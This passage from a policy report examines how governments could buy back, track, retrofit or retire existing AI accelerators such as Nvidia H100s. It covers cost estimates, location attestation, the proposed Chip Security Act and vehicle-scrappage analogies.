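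Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate the size of the second problem. Epoch can name the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

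Even when the owner of the chips is known, the building that houses them may not be. Epoch has identified the data centres that hold about 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for the largest. Its figures also leave out chips smuggled into China. It cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that more than 100,000 chips were smuggled there in 2024, though the estimate is highly uncertain.

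### What others have proposed

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for existing chips. It was written by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. The плan is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site, but they would still own them and could use them remotely.

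Payment is a supporting measure. A government could buy chips, or offer inducements such as cheap electricity to owners who move them to a monitored site. It could also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them and runs them in secret. The team rates such payments as very useful for finding domestic clusters of 16 to 100 H100s and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000. It gives them no role in collecting clusters of 10,000 or more, which governments can find without help.

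Scher and colleagues reject a purely voluntary scheme because some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Existing chips also can't reliably report what they are doing, so inspectors need access to them.

Two related proposals deal with existing chips more briefly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, suggests a census of data centre chips, based partly on manufacturers' records, after which owners might return some for new security hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends limits on direct sales to small buyers, who could instead use chips through cloud companies, because chips spread among many owners are much harder to collect later.

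Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, including the institute's, and concluded that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail. Satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 H100s, which needs large cooling equipment. But a hundred fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning, and the draft treaty's limit is 16. Scher and colleagues concede that this limit would be hard to enforce, and they allow two years to find the smallest clusters. *Article V* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the online version of the treaty's chip article, acknowledges that such staged deadlines would also give a dishonest government more time to hide chips.

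None of these proposals appears to include a budget for buying chips.

### Buying 100,000 H100s

Suppose a government buys 100,000 three-year-old H100s and destroys them. Huang's figures imply an average price of $25,000 per chip when new. If the owner depreciates each chip evenly over six years, its book value after three is $12,500.

Estimating the chip's value from rents gives a similar figure. Suppose the owner rents out the chip for 70 percent of the year at $2.10 an hour, spends $4,500 a year running it and expects rents to fall by 30 percent a year. The owner then makes about $14,700 over three years, which is worth roughly $12,700 today at 10 percent interest. A 20 percent premium to persuade owners to sell would raise the price from $12,500 to $15,000 per chip, or $1.5 billion in total.

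The table uses the vehicle cost formula, with a separate row for the scarcity effect, in which other owners keep their old chips longer because fewer old chips are left. The middle value for the additional share, 50 percent, is close to the estimates for France's schemes of the 1990s and China's current one. The middle value for the scarcity loss, 15 percent, is in line with Jacobsen and van Benthem's result for used cars. The other values are assumptions chosen to show the range.

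| | Unfavourable | Middle | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Additional share | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Lost to the scarcity effect | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Lost to leakage | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Net chips removed | 18,900 | 40,400 | 75,200 |
| Remaining life of each | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| H100-years avoided | 18,900 | 80,800 | 225,700 |
| Cost per H100-year avoided | $79,000 | $19,000 | $6,600 |
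| Time manufacturers need to ship the same capacity | 9 hours | 20 hours | 37 hours |

The last row uses the late-2025 shipping rate of about 49,000 H100-equivalents a day. Even if all 100,000 chips were additional and nothing leaked, the programme would remove the equivalent of two days of shipments, or 7 percent of a month's.

The middle cost is also roughly the price of renting an H100 for a year ($18,400 at $2.10 an hour). A government could spend a similar amount renting the chips and leaving them idle, though other companies would respond to that shortage too.

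If chips lose value as fast as Kshirsagar thinks, the government would pay less for each chip but more for each year of its remaining life. With a four-year life, the same chip would have a book value of $6,250 and one year left. With the premium, the government would pay $7,500 for that year, before counting any of the losses in the table. With a six-year life, it would pay $5,000 a year.

Buying every Hopper chip sold outside China would cost about $65 billion at $15,000 each. The actual cost would be considerably higher, because the government's purchases would push up the price. The buyback would remove the equivalent of less than three months of shipments at the late 2025 rate.

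### Persuading owners to sell

Ireland's generous payment attracted more than enough motorists, while Delaware's $500 attracted few. Companies should respond to price at least as readily as motorists, since they have no sentimental attachment to their chips.

Setting a price would be harder for chips than for cars, because a chip's value depends on rents that can fall by more than two-thirds in a few years. In the example, if the starting rent were $1.05 instead of $2.10, the H100 would earn only about $1,900 before it stopped covering its running costs. An offer of $15,000 would then attract almost every owner, including many who were about to switch off their chips. A government would need to link its offer to current rents or hold regular auctions in which owners name their price.

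The biggest advantage over a vehicle programme is the small number of owners. Officials could negotiate separately with five companies in a few weeks, which would be impossible with hundreds of thousands of motorists. They could agree a different price with each company instead of paying every seller what the most reluctant one demands. They could also set conditions in each contract, such as which chips the company hands over and what it may buy afterwards.

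A company with several hundred thousand H100s may also hold out for a higher price, because it knows the programme can't meet its target without it. The US government could instead take the chips compulsorily, an option scrappage schemes never used. Scher and colleagues point out that the Constitution lets the government take private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation.

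### Which chips would come in

Adverse selection would affect chips differently from cars. Cars of the same age can differ greatly in how far people drive them and how much they pollute, whereas working H100s can all do almost the same amount of computing per hour. The chips differ mainly in how busy they are and how soon their owners plan to replace them. A cloud company about to clear a hall for Blackwell chips would first offer the H100s from that hall, which it was going to stop using soonest anyway.

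Officials could reduce the problem by asking for a year of usage and billing records, which would show more about a chip than an odometer shows about a car. The records wouldn't show the owner's plans for next year, but large companies usually order equipment well ahead, and a contract could require them to disclose those orders.

Selection becomes a much bigger problem if the aim is to locate missing chips. Sellers would not be a random sample of owners, because people who are hiding chips have the strongest reason to stay away. Coming forward could expose how they got them. About one in 20 H100-equivalents is unaccounted for, on Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure, so even with a random sample, 100,000 purchases would bring in about 5,000 missing chips, at $300,000 each. If the buyback excluded the owners that Epoch can already name, a random sample of the rest would raise the share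 to about one in five and cut the cost to nearly $70,000 per missing chip.

Some chips are unrecorded only because nobody has asked about them. A university or start-up with 50 H100s has no reason to hide them and would probably register them if the law required it. Requiring registration would cost far less than buying the chips. A payment might persuade owners who distrust the government or don't want the paperwork, which may be why Scher and colleagues expect payments to work best for small clusters.

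Smuggled chips would be the hardest for a buyback to reach. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably entered China illegally. Export controls can make a chip worth more there than in the United States. Epoch cites a report that Chinese buyers paid about $280,000 for a server with eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That is about $35,000 per chip, compared with Epoch's estimate of about $30,700 for an H100 in 2023. An offer based on American prices would not attract the owners of smuggled chips, even with a promise not to prosecute. In April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to sell the H200 legally in China, which should reduce the price difference.

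Because of the same demand, the money might be better spent on buying chips when their owners are ready to sell them. Nvidia sold the 4.3 million Hopper chips over about three years, so if they all last equally long, owners will retire about 1.4 million a year. Many are now in data centres that the authorities know about or could easily find. When a company sells them to a dealer, some may end up in small unregistered clusters or in China. A government could require the largest owners to offer it their chips before selling them to anyone else. It would then buy the chips just before they become hard to trace, when they are worth least to their owners. The value of the scheme depends on how many chips would otherwise have disappeared, which is unknown.

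### What would replace the capacity

In Knittel's example, extra driving cancelled the fuel saving only if the new car covered about 50 percent more miles than the old one. A new accelerator easily exceeds the old one's output by more than that, because its owner bought it to do more work. A buyback that required owners to replace their old chips with new ones would therefore fail to reduce capacity. Exchanging 100,000 H100s for the same number of chips as fast as a TPU v7 would add 130,000 H100-equivalents of capacity, except where owners would have bought the new chips anyway.

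Even without a trade-in condition, a buyback could end up paying companies to modernise. The seller of a chip receives $15,000 and frees about 1.4 kilowatts of power and cooling. Where electricity limits what a data centre can install, that power may be worth more to the company than the chip was. Kshirsagar cites a data firm's index that rates Blackwell chips as roughly 25 times as efficient. Even if the real advantage is much smaller, new chips on the same power supply would do more work than the ones the government destroyed.

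In the short run, a shortage of new chips could prevent this. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and three firms make the fast memory that accelerators need. If they are already producing as much as they can, an extra order from the seller only takes chips away from another customer, and total capacity falls by the capacity of the chips destroyed. The effect would last until factories expanded, and they have been expanding fast enough for total capacity to more than triple each year. The example's $1.5 billion is about 0.15 percent of annual capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI puts at nearly $1 trillion.

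A limit on new chips would change the result. Under a cap like Singapore's cap on cars, capacity that a government bought and destroyed would stay out of use unless officials issued new permits. The draft treaty would track newly made chips and restrict how anyone may use them, but it would let existing chips keep running, since people could go on using existing AI models without training more powerful ones.

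### Proving that the chips are gone

American trade-ins were hardly worth diverting once their engines had been ruined, but German detectives suspected that many cars in their country's scheme had gone abroad. An H100 would be more tempting to divert than either country's cars, because it fits in a small box and is worth about eight times the $1,500 that a dishonest dealer could gain from the pickup in the earlier example.

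Checking is also easier because most of the chips are in large data centres, so a few teams of inspectors could cover many of them. Each chip has a serial number that officials can compare with the manufacturer's sales records. Inspectors could read the number, test the chip and shred it in one visit, before anyone could swap it.

Testing that each chip works is essential, just as it was essential to require that trade-ins be drivable. If owners replace 0.45 percent of their chips each year, about 19,000 of the 4.3 million Hopper chips fail annually. Without the test, owners would hand those in first, at $15,000 each. A government might still want to buy failed chips, since a repair shop could make some of them work again, but at a much lower price. The draft treaty counts a broken chip as working until officials certify its destruction, and it bars anyone from selling the parts without permission.

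The government doesn't need to shred the chips if it only wants to know where they are. It could keep the 100,000 H100s in a monitored data centre and rent them out. That would preserve $1.25 billion of equipment, at $12,500 per chip, and the government might recover most of the $1.5 billion in rent.

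## What a retrofit order or end date for old AI accelerators would require

A retrofit order would let companies keep their old chips but make them add a way to show where each one is. Unlike a particulate filter, which cuts the soot from every mile a truck drives, location software doesn't change how much computing a chip can do. The order would therefore help a government that wants to know where chips are, but not one that wants less AI computing. An end date could serve either aim if officials could find the chips. Calculations below without a named source are this report's own.

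### What can be added to a chip already sold

Nvidia's recent chips can prove their identity over a network through a process called attestation. The chip signs a record of its firmware and settings with a key stored on the chip. A verifier then checks the signature and compares the record with values Nvidia publishes. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the process is identical for single Hopper and Blackwell chips.

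Attestation identifies a chip but does not show where it is. Transformer describes a method for checking its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with its signed identity, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply takes 8 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 4 travelling each way, so the chip is within 800 kilometres. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away.

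A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The method also can't identify the building a chip is in, and it works poorly near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so even a reply within 2 milliseconds wouldn't show which country the chip was in. Transformer reports successful demonstrations on H100s.

Inspection works on chips of any age. At a site with 100,000 chips, an inspector who checks 300 serial numbers at random has a 95 percent chance of discovering a missing chip if 1 percent are missing. If only 0.1 percent are missing, the chance falls to 26 percent, and the inspector would have to check about 3,000 serial numbers to bring it back to 95 percent. Inspectors could also put tamper-evident seals on servers to see at the next visit whether anyone had opened them.

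Stopping a chip from working in the wrong place is much harder. In 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who had designed chips, wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. Nvidia says its chips contain no switch that could do this. A lock that owners couldn't easily remove would probably have to be part of the chip or its enclosure. Aarne and Petrie suggest that owners return some chips for new security hardware, but those chips would be out of service in the meantime.

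| Option | A100 | H100 and H200 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and seals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inventory through Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software | Not supported | Yes | Yes |
| Attestation through Fleet Intelligence | Not supported | Not supported | Yes |
| Attestation through Nvidia's separate tools | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Location from signal delay | No known demonstration | Demonstrated on the H100 | Probably, since attestation works the same way |
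| Lock against unauthorised use | Probably needs new hardware | Probably needs new hardware | Probably needs new hardware |

### Nvidia's own software

In 2025 Nvidia announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence, which it described as an opt-in service for monitoring the temperature, power use and faults of chips in data centres. The owner installs a small program on each server to send data to Nvidia's cloud service. The program is open source, so owners can check what it sends, and it can't change how the chip works. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia therefore could not switch off a smuggled chip even if the software revealed it.

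On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company presented this as a way to combat smuggling. The neoclouds must be able to show auditors from the Commerce Department's export control bureau which chips they have and where. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will inspect sites after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties.

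The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time. Even if all of them were Hoppers, that would be about 2 percent of the 4.3 million sold outside China. Other owners can still choose whether to install the software, and according to NVIDIA's *User Interface Guide*, it shows only the servers that owners have enrolled.

Coverage also varies by chip generation. Nvidia lists Hopper, Blackwell and its newest generation, Vera Rubin, as supported, but offers attestation only on the last two. An auditor using only Fleet Intelligence to check an H100, which is a Hopper chip, would have to rely more on what the owner's server reports. Nvidia could probably add attestation for Hopper, since its separate tools already support it.

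### What the Chip Security Act would cover

A U.S. House committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December Eastland reported that Tim Scott, the last congressional leader whose approval it needed, had agreed to keep it in the final package with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass that package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

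The final wording may differ from the version by Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, but that text shows how the rule would work. Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for controlled data centre chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism could be:

- periodic inspections or inventories where the chips are in use
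- regular statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips under secure control
- location checks using signals from a trusted server
- another method that the department considers reliable.

Huizenga's earlier amendment (House Rules Committee, 2025) required a mechanism that allowed location verification. An A100 can comply if inspections are accepted. The 2026 text does not direct the department to require physical hardware changes for location checks, demand a kill switch or apply the rule to chips in the United States.

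Whether an old chip falls under the rule depends on what its owner does with it. Suppose a Malaysian company installed an H100 in 2024. The rule doesn't apply while the company keeps using the chip, but it does if the company sells it to another Malaysian company in 2028, because American export law treats a change of user as a transfer. The rule also applies if the company sends the chip to Thailand. An H100 in Texas is exempt until someone exports it.

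One part of Huizenga's text might reach further because it sets no earliest export date. It would let the department verify the location and ownership of exported chips and keep a record of them. But officials could demand information for that record only from people involved with chips "being exported" or transferred, so they could have trouble tracing chips that left years ago.

Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be compulsory and the inspections unannounced. Rehman also objects that the deadline for the first mechanisms has slipped from 180 days to a year. Shipment figures support this objection, since at the late-2025 rate manufacturers would ship about 9 million H100-equivalents during the extra 185 days. Even if only half went abroad, those exports would exceed all the Hopper chips sold outside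 China.

Stricter mechanisms could take much longer, possibly until the end of 2030, because the department would have two years to assess possible improvements and then another two to require them.

A location check would not detect a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip is where its owner says it is. In mid-November the Commerce Department announced limits on shipments to Southeast Asia to address this kind of remote access. According to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them. The rule applies to new shipments, not to chips already installed. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate the renting itself, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access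 to AI chips*. Such regulation could cover old chips without requiring a retrofit.

### The dispute over security and cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

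Foster's account is second-hand, but other evidence suggests that tracking is possible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, cites working prototypes on H100s and Nvidia's statement that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations want developers to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" first. The Action Fund replies that nobody can do that while the industry opposes deployment. A gradual rollout would answer much of the trade associations' concern, and Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds could serve as that rollout.

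Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a serious objection to Foster's original plan, because an attacker who controlled such a switch could disable many data centres at once. The objection is weaker against software that can only read data, or against Huizenga's 2026 text, which doesn't direct the department to require kill switches but may not forbid them. Any program that sends information out of a data centre still adds some risk, and some owners keep their systems offline for that reason.

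Foreign customers may also lose trust in American chips. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, CSIS, a Washington research institute, asks whether the Act would preserve or erode that trust, and whether technical controls can replace ordinary enforcement. China's internet regulator had already accused Nvidia of building tracking and remote shutdown into the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denies that its chips contain either feature. Suspicion can therefore arise without a tracking law, though such a law would make it harder to dispel.

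These objections are stronger against an order covering installed chips than against a rule for new ones. Buyers of new chips know the conditions before they pay, and manufacturers can test the security features before delivery. Rapid growth also favours a rule for new chips. If world capacity keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 each year, the chips already in use when a rule begins will make up at most 30 percent of capacity after one year and 9 percent after two. A standard for new vehicles takes far longer to reach most of the fleet. But the old chips would still exist, and a government looking for smuggled ones would still have to find them.

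### Finding the chips and checking the software

California already had a register of trucks when it adopted its rule, but no government appears to have one for AI chips. Nvidia's sales records could be a starting point, but they list the first buyer, who may since have sold the chip. Epoch can name the owners of about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, but often not the buildings that house it. Huizenga's text would allow a register of exported chips but not require one.

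Once owners have installed location software, someone has to notice when it stops reporting. Fleet Intelligence can check integrity every day on the chips whose attestation it supports, far more often than most trucks face a roadside inspection. But a report may be missing because the server has crashed, because it has lost its network connection or because someone has moved it.

Suppose one million chips are enrolled, smugglers have taken 1,000 of them, and 1 percent of the rest are silent for ordinary reasons. About 11,000 chips would be silent, and only 9 percent of those would be stolen or smuggled. Officials would have to follow up the others too, though chips that went silent together would often share one cause. Huizenga's text would let Commerce require reports of failed checks after owners had a reasonable time to repair the mechanism. The few mechanisms that don't work could account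 for most of the harm, as failed filters did in Oakland.

Checking old chips also depends on Nvidia's continued support. Intel, which offers a competing verification service, says that even a local check relies on reference values and certificate records from Nvidia. If Nvidia stopped providing these for Hopper chips such as the H100, officials would lose the normal way to verify them, even if the chips still worked.

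### Where a government could stop a chip that doesn't comply

California could refuse to register trucks that didn't comply, and owners had to renew their registration regularly. Chip owners have no equivalent registration to renew, so a government would need another point at which to enforce a retrofit order or end date.

Nvidia is in regular contact with many owners because it supplies the driver software their chips need. One Nvidia driver page lists the A100 among the supported models. The company could offer updates only to owners whose chips report their location, but chips keep working without updates, and a business that runs the same AI model every day might not need new software for years. Withholding security fixes would also put customers' data at risk. Refusing repairs would give owners even less reason to comply, because at the 0.45 percent yearly failure rate found in Illinois,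 an owner of 1,000 chips would lose four or five a year.

A law could instead forbid data centres to host unregistered chips, much as California holds companies responsible for the trucks they hire. This would work best when chip owners rent space in large commercial data centres. The biggest technology companies also run their own sites, where they would be policing themselves. Owners of smaller clusters could avoid commercial data centres altogether, since a hundred H100s fit in a shipping container.

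Wanting to buy more chips is probably a cloud company's strongest reason to enrol the ones it already has. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports a claim that cloud companies there must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia has also been asking cloud customers to promise not to put chips in restricted places or let restricted companies use them remotely. But owners who don't plan to buy again, or who buy only second-hand, can ignore such conditions. Nvidia would also lose money by refusing customers who break them.

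Resale gives officials another opportunity to check a chip, and the Chip Security Act would use it for transfers abroad. Unlike vehicle registration, resale may happen only once in several years or never, and officials can use it only if the seller acts openly. Ownership certificates would help if data centres and repair shops refused chips without them.

Export licensing normally applies before a chip leaves the United States, which is too late for the millions already abroad. The Commerce Department could make a company's licence for new chips depend on whether the company can account for its old ones. This wouldn't affect companies that use chips only inside the United States.

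None of these checkpoints reaches every owner regularly. A retrofit order would probably need a new one, such as an annual permit for any site with more than a set number of chips. Officials could easily enforce the permit at a large data centre, but they would still have to find the small ones.

### Owners who can't comply

Nvidia doesn't charge for Fleet Intelligence, so owners of H100s would not face the $15,000 bills that small trucking companies struggled to finance. The order would be harder to meet for owners of A100s, which the software doesn't support, and for owners who keep their data centres offline. In another statement, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that on-site audits give offline sites a way to comply. Audits would also give owners of A100s a way to comply.

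Audits cost small owners more per chip. Suppose each visit costs $5,000. A university with eight A100s would pay $625 per chip, while a company with 8,000 would pay 63 cents. If each of the university's chips could earn $1.35 an hour for 70 percent of the year, the visit would cost about 7.5 percent of that income. The government could inspect small sites for free or help owners move their chips to a monitored data centre. It could also offer a buyback only for chips that can't be made compliant at an affordable cost. Unlike California's extensions, these measures would help the owners in difficulty without giving everyone else more time.

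### Setting an end date

The Chip Security Act sets no date after which owners must stop using old chips. If a government did set one, many of the chips might be out of use by then. The table assumes that Nvidia sold its Hopper chips evenly from 2023 to 2025 and that each lasts the same number of years, within Epoch's range of three to six.

| End date | Already retired if chips last 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years |
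|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| End of 2028 | 100% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| End of 2029 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| End of 2030 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |

An end date in 2027 could affect most Hopper chips, while one in 2030 might affect few or none. Most A100s are older and would probably be out of use sooner. Even an early date would barely reduce total computing capacity. Hopper chips made up about a fifth of world capacity at the end of 2025, but at the current growth rate they would make up only 2 percent by the end of 2027.

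Retirement can also make chips harder to track, because dealers may resell them to unknown buyers. A rule setting an end date would have to make owners prove that they destroyed their chips or transferred them to a known site. Otherwise, old chips could leave the country the way old trucks left California.

Owners who know the end date may also sell their accelerators abroad before it arrives. In the buyback example, an H100 earned its owner about $8,400 after running costs in the first year, $4,500 in the second and $1,800 in the third, then stopped covering its costs. An end date three years away would therefore cost the owner nothing. The owner would lose $1,800 with two years' notice and $6,300 with one year's notice, while a buyer in a country without the rule could still earn the full $14,700. Shorter notice gives owners more reason to sell abroad, so export checks would need to start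 when the government announced the date.

Longer notice reduces this pressure but gives owners more time to lobby for an extension. A government could instead set the end date when it allows the original sale, as Singapore does for cars. Buyers would then pay less for a chip with a short permitted life. This wouldn't cover chips already sold, and customers would try to buy before the rule began, as truck fleets did before the 2007 emission standard. Chip buyers could do so only if manufacturers had chips to spare, though some might have their orders delivered sooner to countries where the rule was about to begin.

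Any exemptions would have to fit the rule's aim. California's exemption for little-used trucks made sense because those trucks emitted little soot. An idle chip does no computing, but its owner can put it to full use within minutes, and officials would need reliable usage records to notice. If the government's aim is to locate chips, low use is no reason to exempt them.

Exempting small owners would avoid a lot of paperwork. But if the limit were 100 H100s, a thousand exempt owners could together hold up to 100,000, as many as the government bought in the buyback example. This might be acceptable if the aim were to restrict the largest training projects, which need many chips working together. It would be a serious gap in an effort to find missing chips, because those are probably more common in small clusters than in large data centres.
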